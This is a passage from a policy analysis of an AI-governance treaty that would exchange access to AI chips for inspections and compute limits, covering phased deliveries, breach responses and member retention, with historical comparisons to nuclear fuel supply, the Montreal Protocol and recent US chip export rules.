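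A government that joined the treaty only to get chips might comply on paper while its regulator ignored what a valuable data center tenant was doing. Local governments often do this when a distant authority regulates profitable industries. During China's campaign against air pollution in the 2010s, some local officials disabled monitors and under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

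The coalition can reduce this risk by making deliveries depend on what its own inspectors see and by treating missing information as evidence against the operator. The November rule already does something similar. If a data centre won't tell a supplier about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule's threshold is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while the MIRI draft would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16.

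Sham compliance would be much harder to detect under a treaty that also restricted research. Inspectors can count chips, but a few researchers working on a better training method need very little equipment. The MIRI draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to detect such research, and a government with no interest in the rules could obstruct all three.

#### Phased deliveries

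The coalition sends 100,000 accelerators a year instead of all 400,000 at once. The table assumes that each accelerator is useful for four years. The last column shows the combined years of use the state would still get from the delivered accelerators if it left the treaty the day after a delivery and kept them.

| Delivery | Condition | Accelerator-years the state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| First 100,000 | Ratification, a law in force and a full count of existing chips | 400,000 |
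| Second 100,000 | A year of inspections without obstruction | 700,000 |
| Third 100,000 | Operators' records match inspectors' checks | 900,000 |
| Fourth 100,000 | The same, with earlier faults corrected | 1,000,000 |
| All 400,000 at once | Ratification only | 1,600,000 |

Phased delivery protects the coalition best at the beginning, when it knows least about the new member. A state that left after the first delivery would keep a quarter of what a single shipment would have given it. After the fourth delivery it would keep more than 60%, and that share would not fall later, because each new batch would replace one that had become obsolete. The coalition could also make the early batches less useful for training by limiting the connections between chips. Belfield suggests exporting chips with such limits to countries that could not buy ordinary ones.

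Whether one batch is enough to do harm depends on what the treaty forbids. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours. They would reach 10²⁶ operations, the level Belfield describes as a common threshold for extra government scrutiny, in about 12 days, but would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁹, which he thinks a leading training run could use by 2030. Newer chips would shorten all these times. Phased delivery can thus keep a host state from overtaking the leading developers, but it could not physically stop that state from breaking a strict limit like MIRI's.

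#### Response to a breach

The response should depend on the offence, since a late report doesn't justify the same penalty as a secret training run. The coalition could first ask for an explanation and then send inspectors. If the explanation was false or the state refused to admit the inspectors, the coalition would withhold the next delivery, then software updates and repairs, and finally expel the state.

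The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for the early stages. A member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, and must admit inspectors within 24 hours if the council orders a special inspection. These deadlines are still far too long to interrupt a three-hour run. Inspectors at the site would have to notice it, or the chips would need a remote off switch. The council must also approve special inspections unanimously, so either the United States or China could block one to protect a friendly government.

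Some penalties can extend beyond chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department may use import restrictions and entity listings against countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. Treaty members could use such penalties against a member that no longer needed the coalition's chips, though they would also hurt themselves by doing so.

### Keeping members once they can buy chips elsewhere

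When good Chinese chips are available, access to the coalition's chips may no longer be enough to keep a member in the treaty. Let D be everything else the state would lose by leaving. It then has reason to stay as long as

A − B + D > C

In the example at the start, better Chinese chips reduced A − B to 3, while C, the burden of following the rules, was 4. The state would stay in the treaty if D were more than 1, or if C fell below 3. A coalition that expects its lead to shrink can therefore use the years before that happens to raise D and lower C.

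Dependence on servicing and software raises D. EnterpriseAM notes that much of the software running on the Gulf's American chips comes from OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle. A state that switched to Huawei's chips might have to replace some of that software too. This dependence could last longer than the lead in chips, but it isn't permanent.

Monitoring equipment makes it harder for a state to leave the treaty secretly, though it doesn't give the state a reason to stay. Cameras and chip registries keep working after better Chinese chips arrive, and other members would notice if the state removed them. The monitoring must cover those Chinese chips too, because a treaty that tracked only the coalition's exports would miss more of the state's computing power as it bought from Huawei. The treaty should therefore define its obligations by computing power, whoever made the chips, as the MIRI draft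 does.

Domestic institutions lower C because, by the time a state considers leaving, it has already paid most of the cost of setting up a regulator, training inspectors and adapting data centres. Companies that have adapted may also object if the government lets competitors ignore the rules. Belfield expects such institutions to create their own pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. This seems more likely in a country with a large domestic AI industry than in one that mainly rents data-centre space to foreign companies, which could move elsewhere if the rules changed.

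The coalition can also offer benefits that don't depend on its lead in chips, such as money, access to markets or military protection. Protection may be worth a lot in the Gulf, where attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE. Help with adapting AI models to local needs, which O'Keefe suggests, could also be useful, but only while the coalition's models are better than the free alternatives.

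Investments in member countries have a similar effect. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. The UAE would risk these assets if it broke an agreement with the United States, and it profits when American AI companies do well. Few other potential havens have invested on this scale.

A shared fear of dangerous AI would be the most durable reason to stay in the treaty. Belfield and the MIRI researchers both expect governments to want rules because an unsafe system built abroad could harm their own people. A government that believes this would want most of the rules anyway, so much of C disappears. But the least worried governments are also the most likely to become havens, so chips and other benefits matter most for them.

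### Why each side may doubt the other

Even a bargain that benefits both sides can fail if neither trusts the other to keep it. The member might leave the treaty once it has the chips. The supplier might wait until the member depends on its chips and then demand something new.

The MIRI draft sets the strictest terms for withdrawal. A member must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, send its large chip clusters and chipmaking tools abroad or destroy them. Scher and colleagues recognise, when discussing North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that a government determined to keep its chips could refuse, so they also mention stronger options. These include chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and data centres in third countries, which could seize the equipment.

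All of these options make the member more dependent on the supplier's good faith, which recent American policy gives members reason to doubt. The 2025 restriction on chip design software for China lasted only weeks. In July 2026 the United States gave the UAE generous terms without defining what G42 and Core42 would have to do to become American companies. Four months later it issued the November rule, which took effect three days after its release. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule extends licence requirements to countries including the UAE but exempts deals that involve only preapproved entities. Preapproved companies may notice little change, but the terms changed quickly for others.

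Doubts about the supplier reduce what its offer is worth. Let p be the chance that the supplier cuts off the chips even though the member has followed the rules. If the member would then fall back on its best alternative while still bearing the full burden of the treaty, it should join only when

(1 − p) × (A − B) > C

With the original values of 10, 3 and 4, the left side is 7 × (1 − p), so the state should refuse if it thinks p is above about 43%. At that point the coalition would gain more by making its promise believable than by offering somewhat better chips.

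The treaty could prevent any single supplier from deciding alone to suspend deliveries. It could list the only grounds for suspension and require a finding by a panel on which the supplier has no veto. O'Keefe suggests that allies set up procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the most powerful members, and the same procedures could protect the states that buy chips. The treaty should also fix the conditions of supply for several years. The MIRI draft is weak on this point because the two council members could add obligations that nobody else had accepted, and a state that left in protest would have to give up its chips.

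American law also makes it hard to guarantee chip access. A president can promise licences, but Congress can later forbid them, as it may soon do for sales of advanced chips to China. A promise written into legislation would be harder to reverse, though a later Congress could still repeal it. Buyers will therefore probably want some of the benefit up front, but the coalition should avoid this if it worries that they will leave.

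Phased exchange is a reasonable compromise because neither side has to risk more than it can bear to lose at one time. The state could take on its obligations in stages as well, opening more sites to inspectors as more chips arrive. Each completed stage also gives both sides some evidence of how the other behaves. But this works only while both expect the exchange to continue. If they can foresee the year when China will sell equally good chips, the supplier has a reason to press for concessions before then, and the member has a reason to delay its most burdensome commitments until afterward.

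## What supply advantages have bought in earlier agreements

The United States sold enriched uranium only to countries that accepted nuclear inspections, and members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, agreed not to trade certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. Most countries accepted both sets of rules and still keep them, although the trade threats were only part of the reason. Since 2023 the United States has also traded access to AI chips, but mostly in return for investment and weaker ties to China.

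### Enriched uranium and nuclear inspections

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3–5% uranium-235, and bombs need around 90%. Enrichment raises the share, and a plant built to make reactor fuel can be adapted to make bomb material. By selling fuel on good terms, the United States gave other countries less reason to build such plants.

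From the mid-1950s to the early 1970s, the United States supplied almost all the enriched uranium sold outside the Soviet bloc, using three huge plants it had built for its weapons programme. Buyers had to promise to use the fuel peacefully and accept safeguards, which are records and inspections designed to reveal whether any material has gone missing. American inspectors did this work at first, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) later took over most of it. Despite its near-monopoly, the United States gave better terms to the customers it most wanted. In 1958 it agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six Western European states, carry out its own inspections.

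European demand soon outgrew those terms. During the 93rd Congress (1973–74), a subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered raising the 215,000-kilogram limit on U.S. transfers of uranium-235 to Euratom. A large reactor used about 25 tonnes of fuel a year at roughly 3.3% enrichment, or 825 kilograms of uranium-235. At that rate, 215,000 kilograms would have fueled fewer than nine reactors for 30 years, and European governments were planning dozens.

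#### What the fuel bought

Dozens of countries signed fuel agreements. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, then required much more of members without nuclear weapons, which had to give up the right to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. West Germany and Italy ratified it in 1975 and Japan in 1976. All three relied on American fuel, but they also relied on American military protection, so the fuel supply alone doesn't explain why they ratified.

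India is a better test of what fuel alone could achieve, because it had no American alliance to lose. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply two reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. The fuel secured only inspections of those reactors. India never joined the NPT, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor.

#### The 1974 halt and the 1978 law

In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new uranium enrichment contracts because existing orders took up its plants' full capacity. Customers learned that American supply could fail for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour.

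Brazil's orders for its next reactors became conditional. A year later it agreed to buy reactors and a complete fuel cycle, including enrichment, from West Germany. Brazil had been looking for enrichment technology since the 1950s, and the halt gave it a better argument for acquiring it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 changed the terms for existing customers too. To keep buying, a country without nuclear weapons had to put all its nuclear facilities under safeguards, including those it had built without American help. The law also directed the president to renegotiate old agreements so that customers would need US consent before reprocessing American fuel to separate out the plutonium.

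Euratom resisted the US consent requirement, and it could hold out for 18 years because its members could buy from other suppliers. The United States briefly stopped shipments in 1978 but resumed them once the Europeans agreed to talk. Successive presidents then exempted Euratom from the requirement every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

India refused to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. President Jimmy Carter approved the last American shipments of fuel for the Tarapur reactors in 1980, and in 1982 the American and Indian governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. France kept the inspections at Tarapur, so India remained bound by the original conditions, but the United States did not get the stricter ones it had sought.

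#### Urenco and Eurodif

Both of the European companies that broke the monopoly began before the 1974 halt and the 1978 law, so American pressure did not prompt their creation. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the treaty behind Urenco in March 1970, after years of research into centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. France and several partners founded Eurodif in 1973.

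Earlier American conduct may have encouraged them. In 1973 the United States began to require customers to commit to purchases about eight years before delivery, and France had long wanted fuel that Washington couldn't cut off. But there was also a commercial motive, since everyone expected demand for reactor fuel to soar. The halt probably helped the new companies win orders, but someone would have had to build more plants in any case, because the American ones had no room for new orders.

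Congress tightened the terms in 1978, when American fuel was becoming easier to replace because utilities were already cancelling reactors and the expected shortage was turning into a surplus.

The United States also lost ground in uranium enrichment for technical reasons. American plants enriched uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers, while centrifuges use about 90% less electricity for the same work, according to Breakthrough Journal. The privatised American enrichment company did not modernise, eventually went bankrupt and closed its last enrichment plant in May 2013. A friendlier export policy would not have made its plants competitive with the cheaper technology.

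The spread of enrichment led to weapons proliferation as well as lost influence. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home in the mid-1970s. Pakistan used them for its bomb programme, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

NPT membership nevertheless survived after the United States lost its monopoly. In 1978 the main suppliers, including France and the Soviet Union, published common conditions for nuclear exports. In 1992 they agreed to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, a condition the United States had demanded alone in 1978. North Korea is the only state that has announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and its reactors never ran on American fuel.

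### The Montreal Protocol

A few American, European and Japanese companies made most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the 1980s. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosols and foam until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs and later to end it. It gave developing countries an extra ten years.

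The producers' supply advantage was weak because CFCs are fairly easy to make, and a country refused them could build its own factory. The treaty therefore did more than withhold the chemicals. From 1990 its members stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and an amendment banned exports to them from 1993. Members also agreed to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs, although the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme exempts equipment that helps to recover, recycle or replace them.

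The ban on imports could extend to finished goods. Brack explains in *Trade and the Montreal Protocol* that members had three years after the treaty took effect to list products containing the chemicals. Members that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of those products from non-members. South Korea exported refrigerators and cars with CFCs in their cooling systems, so it had a great deal to lose, and it joined in 1992.

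#### Why the members rarely had to carry out the threat

The cost of staying out rises with the number of members. Let s be the share of a country's export market that lies inside the treaty, L what the country would lose if it could sell to nobody abroad, and C the cost of complying. On trade grounds alone it should join when

s × L > C

Suppose L is 10 and C is 5. If members account for 30% of the market, a country loses 3 by staying out, which is less than C, so it doesn't join. If they account for 60%, it loses 6 and joins. Its own market then closes to outsiders too, which raises s, the members' share of the market, for every country still deciding. Once every country has joined, none is shut out.

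When the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, the countries that had ratified it already accounted for about four-fifths of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. They had announced bans on trade with non-members years ahead, so outsiders had time to join before suffering any loss. Members also lost little by imposing the bans, because keeping out foreign CFCs protected their own chemical companies, which had to make cuts while competitors outside the treaty did not.

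That protection was an aim in itself. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note prepared for negotiations on a plastics treaty, lists two purposes for such clauses, giving outsiders a reason to join and stopping them from benefiting from members' efforts without making similar efforts themselves. Brack found that Montreal's negotiators later disagreed about their motives. Some said the main goal had been participation, while others said it was to stop factories from moving to countries without controls and that wider membership was a side effect.

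Two provisions made the threat more effective. The first let a government that could not or would not join escape the restrictions if it submitted data to prove it was following the rules and the members found that it was. The second, in a later version of the text also published by UNEP, treats a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A country that had joined in 1989 could therefore face trade restrictions on chemicals added afterwards, which gave it a reason to keep ratifying amendments.

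Similar clauses have not always worked. In *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla*, Shepherd finds that the trade provisions of Montreal and the treaties on endangered species and hazardous waste differ a lot in design and use. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste forbids its members to trade waste with non-members, but allows separate agreements with them if those agreements meet comparable standards. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but has never ratified it. American companies can still trade waste with many members through such agreements, so the ban does them little harm.

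#### What money and substitutes contributed

The Montreal Protocol's trade clause did not bring in China and India, which had large home markets and could make CFCs themselves. They wanted help paying for the switch away from CFCs. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised up to $80 million more if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

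Payment creates obligations on both sides. Duval asked in the *Virginia Environmental Law Journal* whether a rich country breaks the treaty if it fails to pay its share, and what happens to developing countries that can't meet the faster deadlines. The treaty recognises that developing countries' ability to comply depends on the promised finance, so a donor that stopped paying would have given them an excuse to stop cutting.

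Substitutes made the treaty much easier to comply with. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. It and its competitors developed replacements to sell instead, and C therefore fell after countries had joined. By 2009 every UN member state had ratified the treaty, and members have repeatedly tightened it.

Cheating still happened. A black market in CFCs grew in the 1990s, when rich countries had stopped making them but others had not. From about 2012, atmospheric measurements showed emissions of one banned CFC rising again, and researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the findings became public and Chinese authorities acted. Anyone with the right instruments could detect a breach from outside the country, but outsiders can rarely detect an AI training run.

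### Chip access since 2023

In October 2023, the United States extended its licence requirement to the Gulf. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), it told officials to presume approval for countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, while applications for China faced a presumption of denial. Even with a presumption of approval, the requirement gave Washington something to negotiate over, because a data-centre company can't plan around a licence that may take a year.

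#### G42 and the Gulf

The Abu Dhabi company G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology firms. In late 2023 it said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a deal that included security assurances to the US and UAE governments. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that the Biden administration spent months helping to broker the deal but failed to reach a broader agreement with the UAE government. Microsoft and the Emiratis grew frustrated waiting for export licences.

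The Trump administration also wanted investment. Licences for Nvidia and the American chip designer Cerebras to supply Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly required buyers to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar they spent at home, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*. The article says this would effectively double buyers' costs, which overstates the burden a little because they would own something in return for the second dollar. The demand was still substantial, and Gulf buyers accepted it.

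Chip access has therefore led to real changes in behaviour. The UAE moved away from Chinese suppliers at a time when Huawei had little to offer, so nobody knows whether the UAE would stay away if Huawei could supply equally good chips in large numbers. American policy has also kept changing, with looser terms for the UAE in July 2026 and tighter ones in November.

#### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025, came closest to a general exchange of chips for commitments. It put 18 close allies in a top group with almost no restrictions and kept the bans on arms-embargoed countries such as China. Every other country fell into a middle group and could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if it signed an agreement with the US government. Companies could apply for trusted status, which raised or removed the caps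 in return for strict security and reporting.

An agreement was thus worth another 50,000 H100-equivalents over three years. That offer was clear, and probably attractive to a country with modest plans. But in May 2025 the UAE was reportedly discussing 500,000 chips a year with the Trump administration. A state with that much money and influence could get far more chips by negotiating alone.

A Carnegie Endowment article criticised the rule for giving middle-group countries no stated way into the top group, which made their lower status look permanent. India and Israel had complained about being left out. The article proposed telling governments that a good enough offer could move them up, without specifying in advance what would qualify. That vagueness would help American negotiators, but a treaty would need to state what earns access, because a government that doesn't know has no reason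 to pass a burdensome law to get it.

The Commerce Department dropped the rule before it could bring any country in. Most of its requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but that month the department told its officials not to enforce them, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The department formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The rule's failure is some evidence of how much support such a scheme had within the United States, but very little evidence of whether other countries would have accepted the terms.

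#### The global licensing draft of 2026

The Trump administration then considered a worldwide system of its own. A draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" went to other government agencies for review on 26 February 2026. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that the draft would require American permission for almost every export of AI accelerators. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without publishing it, so its contents are known only from press reports.

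The draft set conditions by the size of the purchase. Buyers of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would get quick approval. Buyers with medium-sized projects would need clearance before they could apply, and would have to disclose their business and admit American inspectors. A company wanting 200,000 or more chips in one country would need its government to negotiate security assurances with Washington, and would have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

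An American administration was prepared to ask for inspections of foreign data centres, which an AI treaty would need. The inspectors would have checked compliance with export conditions rather than model safety, but they would have needed much the same access.

An official said the withdrawn US rule on AI chip exports had only ever been a draft and that discussions had been preliminary (Business Today, *US withdraws proposed AI chip export rule*, 2026). According to Tom's Hardware, the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement over how to balance security with American influence in the AI market. Before the withdrawal, the Commerce Department had promised not to return to the diffusion rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching and disastrous" (Eastland, *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits*, 2026).

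The department's interim rule of November 2026 instead added licence requirements for particular countries, citing a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips would be diverted (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). It took effect without prior public comment. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that the department has legal authority for every part of the rule. The department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had asked Congress for a law on remote access that has not passed. Governments that are offered chips under such rules have to consider that a court, as well as a new president, might change them.

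#### Pax Silica

Pax Silica has grown quickly. It began in December 2025 with seven signatories, including the United States, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. India became the tenth in February 2026. By the second summit in June, the group had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

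Joining requires very little of a state because the founding declaration is non-binding. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, it neither creates nor removes any agreement between states or with their companies. Its signatories affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and hope for priority access to supplies. The institute expects allies to be supplied before ordinary customers during a disruption, though no text guarantees this.

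At the June summit, 35 governments signed a separate declaration on AI, which MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, as saying that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction". The largest group of countries that Washington has assembled around chips has therefore endorsed nearly the opposite of an agreement to limit AI.

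| Arrangement | What buyers could gain | What the United States wanted | Limits on buyers' own AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf deals, 2024–26 | Chips for named companies | Distance from Chinese suppliers, security measures, investment | None reported |
| Diffusion rule, 2025 | Double the national cap | Adoption of American technology standards and protections | None directly, though large clusters faced caps |
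| Draft licensing rule, 2026 | Licences, faster for small orders | Disclosure, inspections, security assurances, investment | None reported |
| Pax Silica, 2025–26 | Cooperation, perhaps priority | Secure supply chains and light regulation | None |

The group became somewhat more serious on Sunday 15 November, when ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. It sets out the technologies and infrastructure they regard as sensitive and proposes five working groups. Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026) lists Singapore, Israel and the UAE among the ten. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, released the interim rule on the day of the signing.

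That rule tightened licensing for Singapore and the UAE, and Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers would face immediate disruption unless they already had approved status. All three governments had just promised to protect the AI supply chain with the United States through Pax Silica, but membership did not protect them from American export controls. The timing may have been a coincidence. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, while the State Department runs Pax Silica, so the agencies may not have paid much attention to each other's work. That possibility still gives foreign ministries little reason to trust an American offer.

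### Why the earlier rules lasted

Better substitutes for the refrigerants banned by the Montreal Protocol made the treaty cheaper to obey, so C fell. If an AI treaty rewards members with chips, better Chinese accelerators are substitutes for the reward, so they raise B and make membership less valuable. The closest equivalent to a new refrigerant would be a way to build safe and useful AI within the treaty's limits, or cheaper inspections that reveal less about a company's work. Either would help a treaty that requires safety tests but would do little for one that halts development, since the forbidden models could become more valuable every year.

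Montreal's members also gained from carrying out their threat, which made it easy to believe. Refusing to sell chips, by contrast, costs the seller money, and Nvidia and ASML have lobbied against export restrictions. Members could copy Montreal more closely by refusing to buy AI services from data centres in non-member countries. This would protect their own regulated companies and deter a haven state more as membership grew, because a haven needs foreign customers. It would also keep working after the haven could buy Chinese chips. However, customs officers can't inspect AI services at a port, so enforcement would depend on cloud companies and their customers knowing where a model was trained.

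A supply threat does not normally grow stronger with membership in this way. If 50 countries that make no chips join an agreement, the next country can still buy what it could before. Its alternatives shrink only when a new member makes chips, rents out computing power or stops smuggling. The coalition should therefore care more about which countries join than how many, and Pax Silica's growth is a poor measure of the leverage it has gained.

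The Basel Convention shows the danger of letting outsiders get most of a treaty's benefits through side agreements. Exceptions for outsiders can be harmless if they depend on following the same rules as members, as under the Montreal Protocol. Almost every chip deal is now a side agreement, because there is no AI treaty to join. To end these deals, Washington would have to stop using chips to obtain investment or reward allies.

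The Montreal Protocol also set out its penalties years in advance and applied the same terms to everyone. The 1978 uranium law, by contrast, changed the terms for existing customers, and American chip policy has changed direction several times in less than two years. The coalition could fix these shifting terms more easily than any other problem discussed here, though it would need an American government willing to bind itself to fixed ones.

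Safeguards on uranium outlasted the American monopoly mainly because the new suppliers wanted them too. Urenco and Eurodif belonged to American allies, but the Soviet Union was a rival and still required its customers to accept inspections because it didn't want more countries to have nuclear weapons. The same could happen with AI if Beijing came to fear other countries having powerful models. So far, Huawei's reported offers to foreign governments have come with no known requirement for similar safeguards, and a haven state that dislikes the coalition's rules would have good reason to wait for a supplier that doesn't require them.

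## Whether pressure speeds up the loss of control

When the coalition refuses to sell a machine to a Chinese factory, the factory has to buy a Chinese one, find another method or do without. Critics of export controls argue that every refusal therefore makes China stop needing the coalition sooner. The evidence supports this claim for equipment that Chinese companies were already close to making, but it is much weaker for lithography, where Chinese toolmakers lack parts and experience as well as customers.

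### What a refusal gives and takes away

American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) argues that pressure backfires. It says Chinese chipmakers would have remained reluctant to use inferior domestic tools if they could still buy American ones, and that the US controls of October 2022 were "rocket fuel" for Chinese toolmakers. A factory that has to use a domestic machine gives the toolmaker revenue, finds the machine's faults and produces the test data needed for the next model. Since losing access to American tools in January 2025, the memory maker CXMT has become an important testing ground for Chinese equipment.

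State money adds to the effect. In late 2025 Beijing launched a venture fund meant to mobilise up to 1 trillion yuan ($144 billion) for technologies including chips and AI, with an investment horizon of 15 to 20 years. American Affairs forecasts that by 2028 any new Chinese factory could operate with half its tools made in China, even without government support.

But a refusal can also take away help that Chinese toolmakers need. In its analysis of allied controls, CSIS notes that until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy critical parts from American companies and hire American experts. Foreign equipment makers also trained Chinese chipmakers, helped them plan factories and sometimes did research for them on advanced processes. The 2022 controls ended much of this help, though Chinese toolmakers also gained customers.

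Selling freely can also create competitors, so open trade doesn't guarantee that buyers stay dependent. CSIS gives the example of equipment for making solar cells, which the United States never restricted and China now dominates. Tesla bought parts for its Shanghai car factory from local suppliers, which now also serve its Chinese competitors. Both industries are much simpler than chipmaking, so we can't infer from them how fast China would have advanced in lithography without controls.

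### Whether foreign suppliers lose their research money

Pressure could also slow down the companies China is trying to catch. Suppose a toolmaker has revenue of 100 a year and spends 15 on research (the numbers are invented). If its revenue falls to 85, the same research takes up 17.6% of revenue instead of 15%. The company could accept lower profits for a while, but its shareholders might prefer that it cut research.

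American suppliers have lost business. *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues, found that suppliers stopped selling to restricted Chinese customers and struggled to find new ones. The suppliers' market value fell by $130 billion.

Toolmakers did better for a time. CSIS found that sales at the three largest American ones grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. The most likely reason is that Chinese factories were stockpiling machines before the next round of controls. The extra sales helped pay for research, but they will end once the factories have enough machines.

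CSIS has published work on both sides of this question. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* argues that controls "turbocharged" China's efforts to remove American tools from its factories and diverted revenue from American research. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no effect on innovation from the recent controls. *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* adds that a lost sale matters much less if no foreign competitor makes it instead.

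That last point favours acting together. *Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025), written for the think tank ITIF, models a complete break between the American chip industry and China. American companies would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year. Allied companies in South Korea, Europe, Taiwan and Japan would gain about $62 billion between them, and mainland Chinese companies only $9 billion. The allies presumably gain because they can still sell to China. If they also refused to sell, the coalition as a whole would lose more revenue and Chinese companies would face less competition at home.

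### What China would have done anyway

Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose by 25 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, but the controls may not have caused all of that rise. If the share would have risen by 10 points without them, for example, the controls added 15. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so any claim that they sped up the rise depends on an estimate of it.

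China had ambitious plans for chips before the American controls. A 2006 science plan already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. The 2015 roadmap for "Made in China 2025" called for China to make half of its equipment for 90–32 nm chips by 2020, 30% of its equipment for 20–14 nm chips by 2025, and an EUV machine by 2030. The new era of American chip controls began in April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE.

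CSIS collected the research budgets of the eight largest publicly traded Chinese toolmakers and found that they grew very fast both before and after the controls. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021, possibly because the companies could no longer get the same foreign help or because their customers were buying foreign machines while they could. CSIS concedes that its data are inconclusive. The sample also omits SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which are among the most important companies for lithography.

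More recent figures support the critics more strongly. CSIS put Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market at 9.6% in 2023, while the broker Bernstein put it at 15%. Hindustan Times reports that Bernstein's estimate for 2026 is above a quarter. Some of this rise may reflect the end of stockpiling, since the domestic share goes up when factories buy fewer foreign machines. Still, the rise came after the controls had had time to work, and it is too large to dismiss.

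Fear of export controls can lead companies to replace foreign technology, just as the controls themselves can. In 2019, when no significant American controls applied to it, the memory maker YMTC began to remove American technology from its supply chain. The project occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. A coalition that threatens to withhold chips or tools may therefore speed up their replacement even if it never carries out the threat.

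American Affairs argues that before October 2022 people in the Chinese chip industry would have found its present pace inconceivable. CSIS argues that no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop building up that industry. Perry World House largely agrees with CSIS, because Beijing knows that Washington could cut off chips at any time, and so would keep subsidising its industry even if controls were paused. All three could be right if earlier controls changed China's plans and later ones add little. A coalition can't undo the earlier acceleration, so it should count only the acceleration that another refusal would add.

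### What studies of earlier controls found

The most detailed evidence of acceleration comes from a 2007 American rule that required licences for certain goods that could serve military purposes in China. Officials drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses that change to compare Chinese firms that had imported goods still on the list with firms that had imported only goods taken off it, in a sample of 10,382 firms. Its method, difference-in-differences, measures how much more one group changed than the other after the rule, so changes that affected both groups equally cancel out.

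Imports of the controlled goods fell by 89.5% from the United States and by 55.4% from all countries, so other foreign suppliers did not fill the gap. The affected firms increased their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Patent applications rose even more among their Chinese suppliers. The 1,321 suppliers of controlled goods increased their applications related to those goods by 361%, relative to 677 suppliers of goods that officials had taken off the list.

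The last figure sounds larger than it is because these suppliers had hardly patented anything in the field before. The increase was 0.07 applications per supplier per year, or about one extra a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify suppliers from tax records that began in 2014, seven years after the rule. The sample therefore misses suppliers that closed before then and may include some that won their customers because of the rule.

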